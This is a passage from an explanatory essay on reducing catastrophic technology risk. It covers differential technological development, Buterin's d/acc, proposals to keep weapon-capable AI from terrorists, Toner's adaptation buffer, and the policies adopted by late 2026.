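A reader made the more basic objection that inventing a defence doesn't mean people have it. An attacker needs to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok answered that his argument holds if an antidote means something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both appear together. This makes his argument true by definition but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. Vaccinating people or patching hospital computers takes months, which suggests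 that many real defences don't meet his definition.

### Speeding up defences and slowing down dangers

In 2002, Bostrom proposed that people try to choose the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this principle differential technological development. It makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive. Suppose a weapon is due in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 2% a year, or about 10% in total. Delaying the weapon by one year and bringing the defence forward by two would shorten the gap to two years and cut the total risk to about 4%.

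Bostrom answers scientists who say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. He argues that their work must bring the discovery forward by some amount, or it would be a waste of time. Even a month could matter if each month without a defence is dangerous.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical. They didn't succeed for long, since the state of Qin had conquered all the others by 221 BC.

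Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, give a more encouraging example. Governments have promoted low-emission energy to limit climate change, without waiting for people to give up fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues name three kinds of technology worth advancing. Defensive technology protects people from an attack or accident, as clean indoor air would in a pandemic. Safety technology makes a risky technology less dangerous. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For instance, if chemists could make all the useful mirror-image drugs by chemical synthesis, nobody would need a mirror ribosome to make them.

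The approach works only if people can identify dangerous technologies and change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In the original version of their paper, they add that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Mirror bacteria are a good example of a danger recognized early, but many discoveries are harder to judge. For example, research on making vaccines more cheaply might also make it cheaper to produce a pathogen.

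Tabarrok gives another reason why slowing dangerous technologies could backfire. If an international body banned an efficient laser method for enriching uranium, companies that make fuel for power stations would obey, but North Korea might not. The ban would then mostly stop peaceful uses. He therefore prefers that governments speed up good technologies rather than ban bad ones, since mistakes in choosing technologies would then do less harm. His argument is less convincing for research with few peaceful uses, such as deliberately making a virus spread more easily.

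Markets won't necessarily put defences first. A company can charge for a new drug, but it can't charge the whole world for reducing the risk of a pandemic. Nielsen (2024) therefore describes the task as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has popularized a version of the idea that relies less on governments. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called it "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better air filtering, secure software, and tools for checking whether information is true.

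Buterin fears concentrated power as well as catastrophe. Surveillance requires someone to decide who is dangerous, and that person may be wrong or malicious. An air filter protects everyone in the room without anyone making that decision. Where such defences exist, they block the fourth condition with far fewer political drawbacks than the Panopticon.

Buterin's approach is much weaker where no good defence is available. In a 2025 follow-up, he accepted that it might not be enough if superintelligent AI arrived very soon. As a last resort, he suggested building large AI computers so that international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. That would be a powerful central control, even if several bodies had to agree to use it. Stopping a technology everywhere at once is hard to do without concentrating some power.

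### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Another approach is to block the second condition, access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that countries should keep AI that could help build weapons away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose three kinds of protection:

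- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling, for example by building location tracking into the chips.
- *Information security* means protecting the parameters of the most capable models from theft.
- *AI security* means training and monitoring models so that they don't help with attacks, much as DNA companies screen orders.

AI chips have been compared to uranium, since advanced chips are also scarce and hard to make. Even rival governments might cooperate, since neither side gains if terrorists get a powerful new weapon. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their countries could coordinate to prevent groups outside government from misusing AI.

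The comparison with uranium works better for the first group to build a dangerous model than for later ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

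In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a dangerous model cost $100 million to train at first, it would cost about $10 million a little over two years later, which is about what Aum spent on biological weapons. After nine years it would cost less than $10,000. These figures don't account for cheaper chips, or for the chance that somebody steals or publishes a suitable model, which others could then use without paying to train it.

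Controls on chips could therefore delay terrorists' access to a given ability by a few years, but keeping it from them permanently would require increasingly intrusive inspections. Toner thinks such controls are more useful for limiting who can train the best models, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she thinks governments should expect dangerous abilities to spread, and should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when people can see that AI will have a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. She aims to block the fourth condition and would limit access only to gain time.

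The preparations need not involve AI. Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other vital systems to handle attacks, planning how to recover from them, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing treatments that work against many viruses. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and that her list is only a sketch. Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defences to be outside the AI model.

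Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for instance by waiting before they publish a model's parameters. Researchers can also help by predicting the ability earlier. A forecast that arrives a year sooner gives defenders as much extra time as a year's delay in access and restricts nobody, but it only helps if governments act on it.

Governments may not act quickly enough. Open-weight models have been about 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. The new American policy on screening DNA orders will take full effect 29 months after President Trump ordered the revision. If new rules typically take that long, governments would have to start work about two years before the best closed models acquire a dangerous ability to have rules in effect by the time open-weight models acquire it.

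Preparing early may mean acting on forecasts that turn out to be wrong. In 2025 Toner thought it was already clear that models would soon be able to help novices create known pathogens. The laboratory trial held that summer found no detectable advantage on its main measure, so the buffer was probably longer than she expected. Early preparation would still have been worthwhile, since protective equipment and better disease monitoring are also useful in natural pandemics.

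Toner admits that her plan could fail if AI improves very quickly or several new threats arrive at once. She also thinks many supporters of nonproliferation want something closer to her plan than the public debate suggests. When she questions them, some say they want a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent ban.

### What governments and companies have adopted

By late 2026, governments and companies had adopted parts of several proposals but none in full. No government had built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, though some watched their citizens closely. No international body had the power to impose controls on every country.

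Differential technological development has had the most success in biology. Funders have refused to pay for work towards mirror bacteria, and the United States has banned federal funding for some dangerous research on viruses. Britain has funded an AI Biosecurity Lab. Protective technologies have advanced more slowly, and clean indoor air and sewage sequencing are still far from the scale Esvelt wants.

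Controls on AI are patchier. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China under rules that have changed several times, but mainly to compete with a rival state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and protect the models from theft. Leading American companies keep their strongest models on their own computers, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and give some defenders early access to their cyber tools.

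These protections don't cover models that other companies publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, and finds no common standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. This would help create the delay that Toner wants, but a single developer could end the delay for everyone by ignoring the system.

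Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organizations can design rules. This makes it risky to rely on agreements that governments start to negotiate only after a model comes out.

### If defence is always harder

The less demanding proposals all depend on someone eventually developing a good defence. Bostrom points out that differential technological development is not a solution by itself if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage even once technology is fully mature. Buterin's approach has the same weakness. Toner's adaptation period would give people time to prepare, but that time would do little good if no adequate preparation were possible.

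Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists would still delay the catastrophe, which would benefit everyone who would otherwise die sooner. But to prevent it, the controls would have to last as long as the danger did. If they had a 2% chance of failing each year, they would probably fail within 35 years. They would also become harder to maintain as the ability became cheaper, and they would not stop people who could build the weapon without AI.

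Bostrom designed his surveillance proposal for weapons that cannot be defended against. The surveillance would have to catch almost every attacker, in every country, for as long as people knew how to make the weapon, and somebody would have to keep tyrants from controlling it for just as long. It might be enough against a weapon that destroys one city at a time, because civilization could survive a few failures. If one attack could kill billions, the best protection would be not to develop the weapon. That is possible only if scientists recognize the danger early enough and everyone able to build the weapon agrees to stop.
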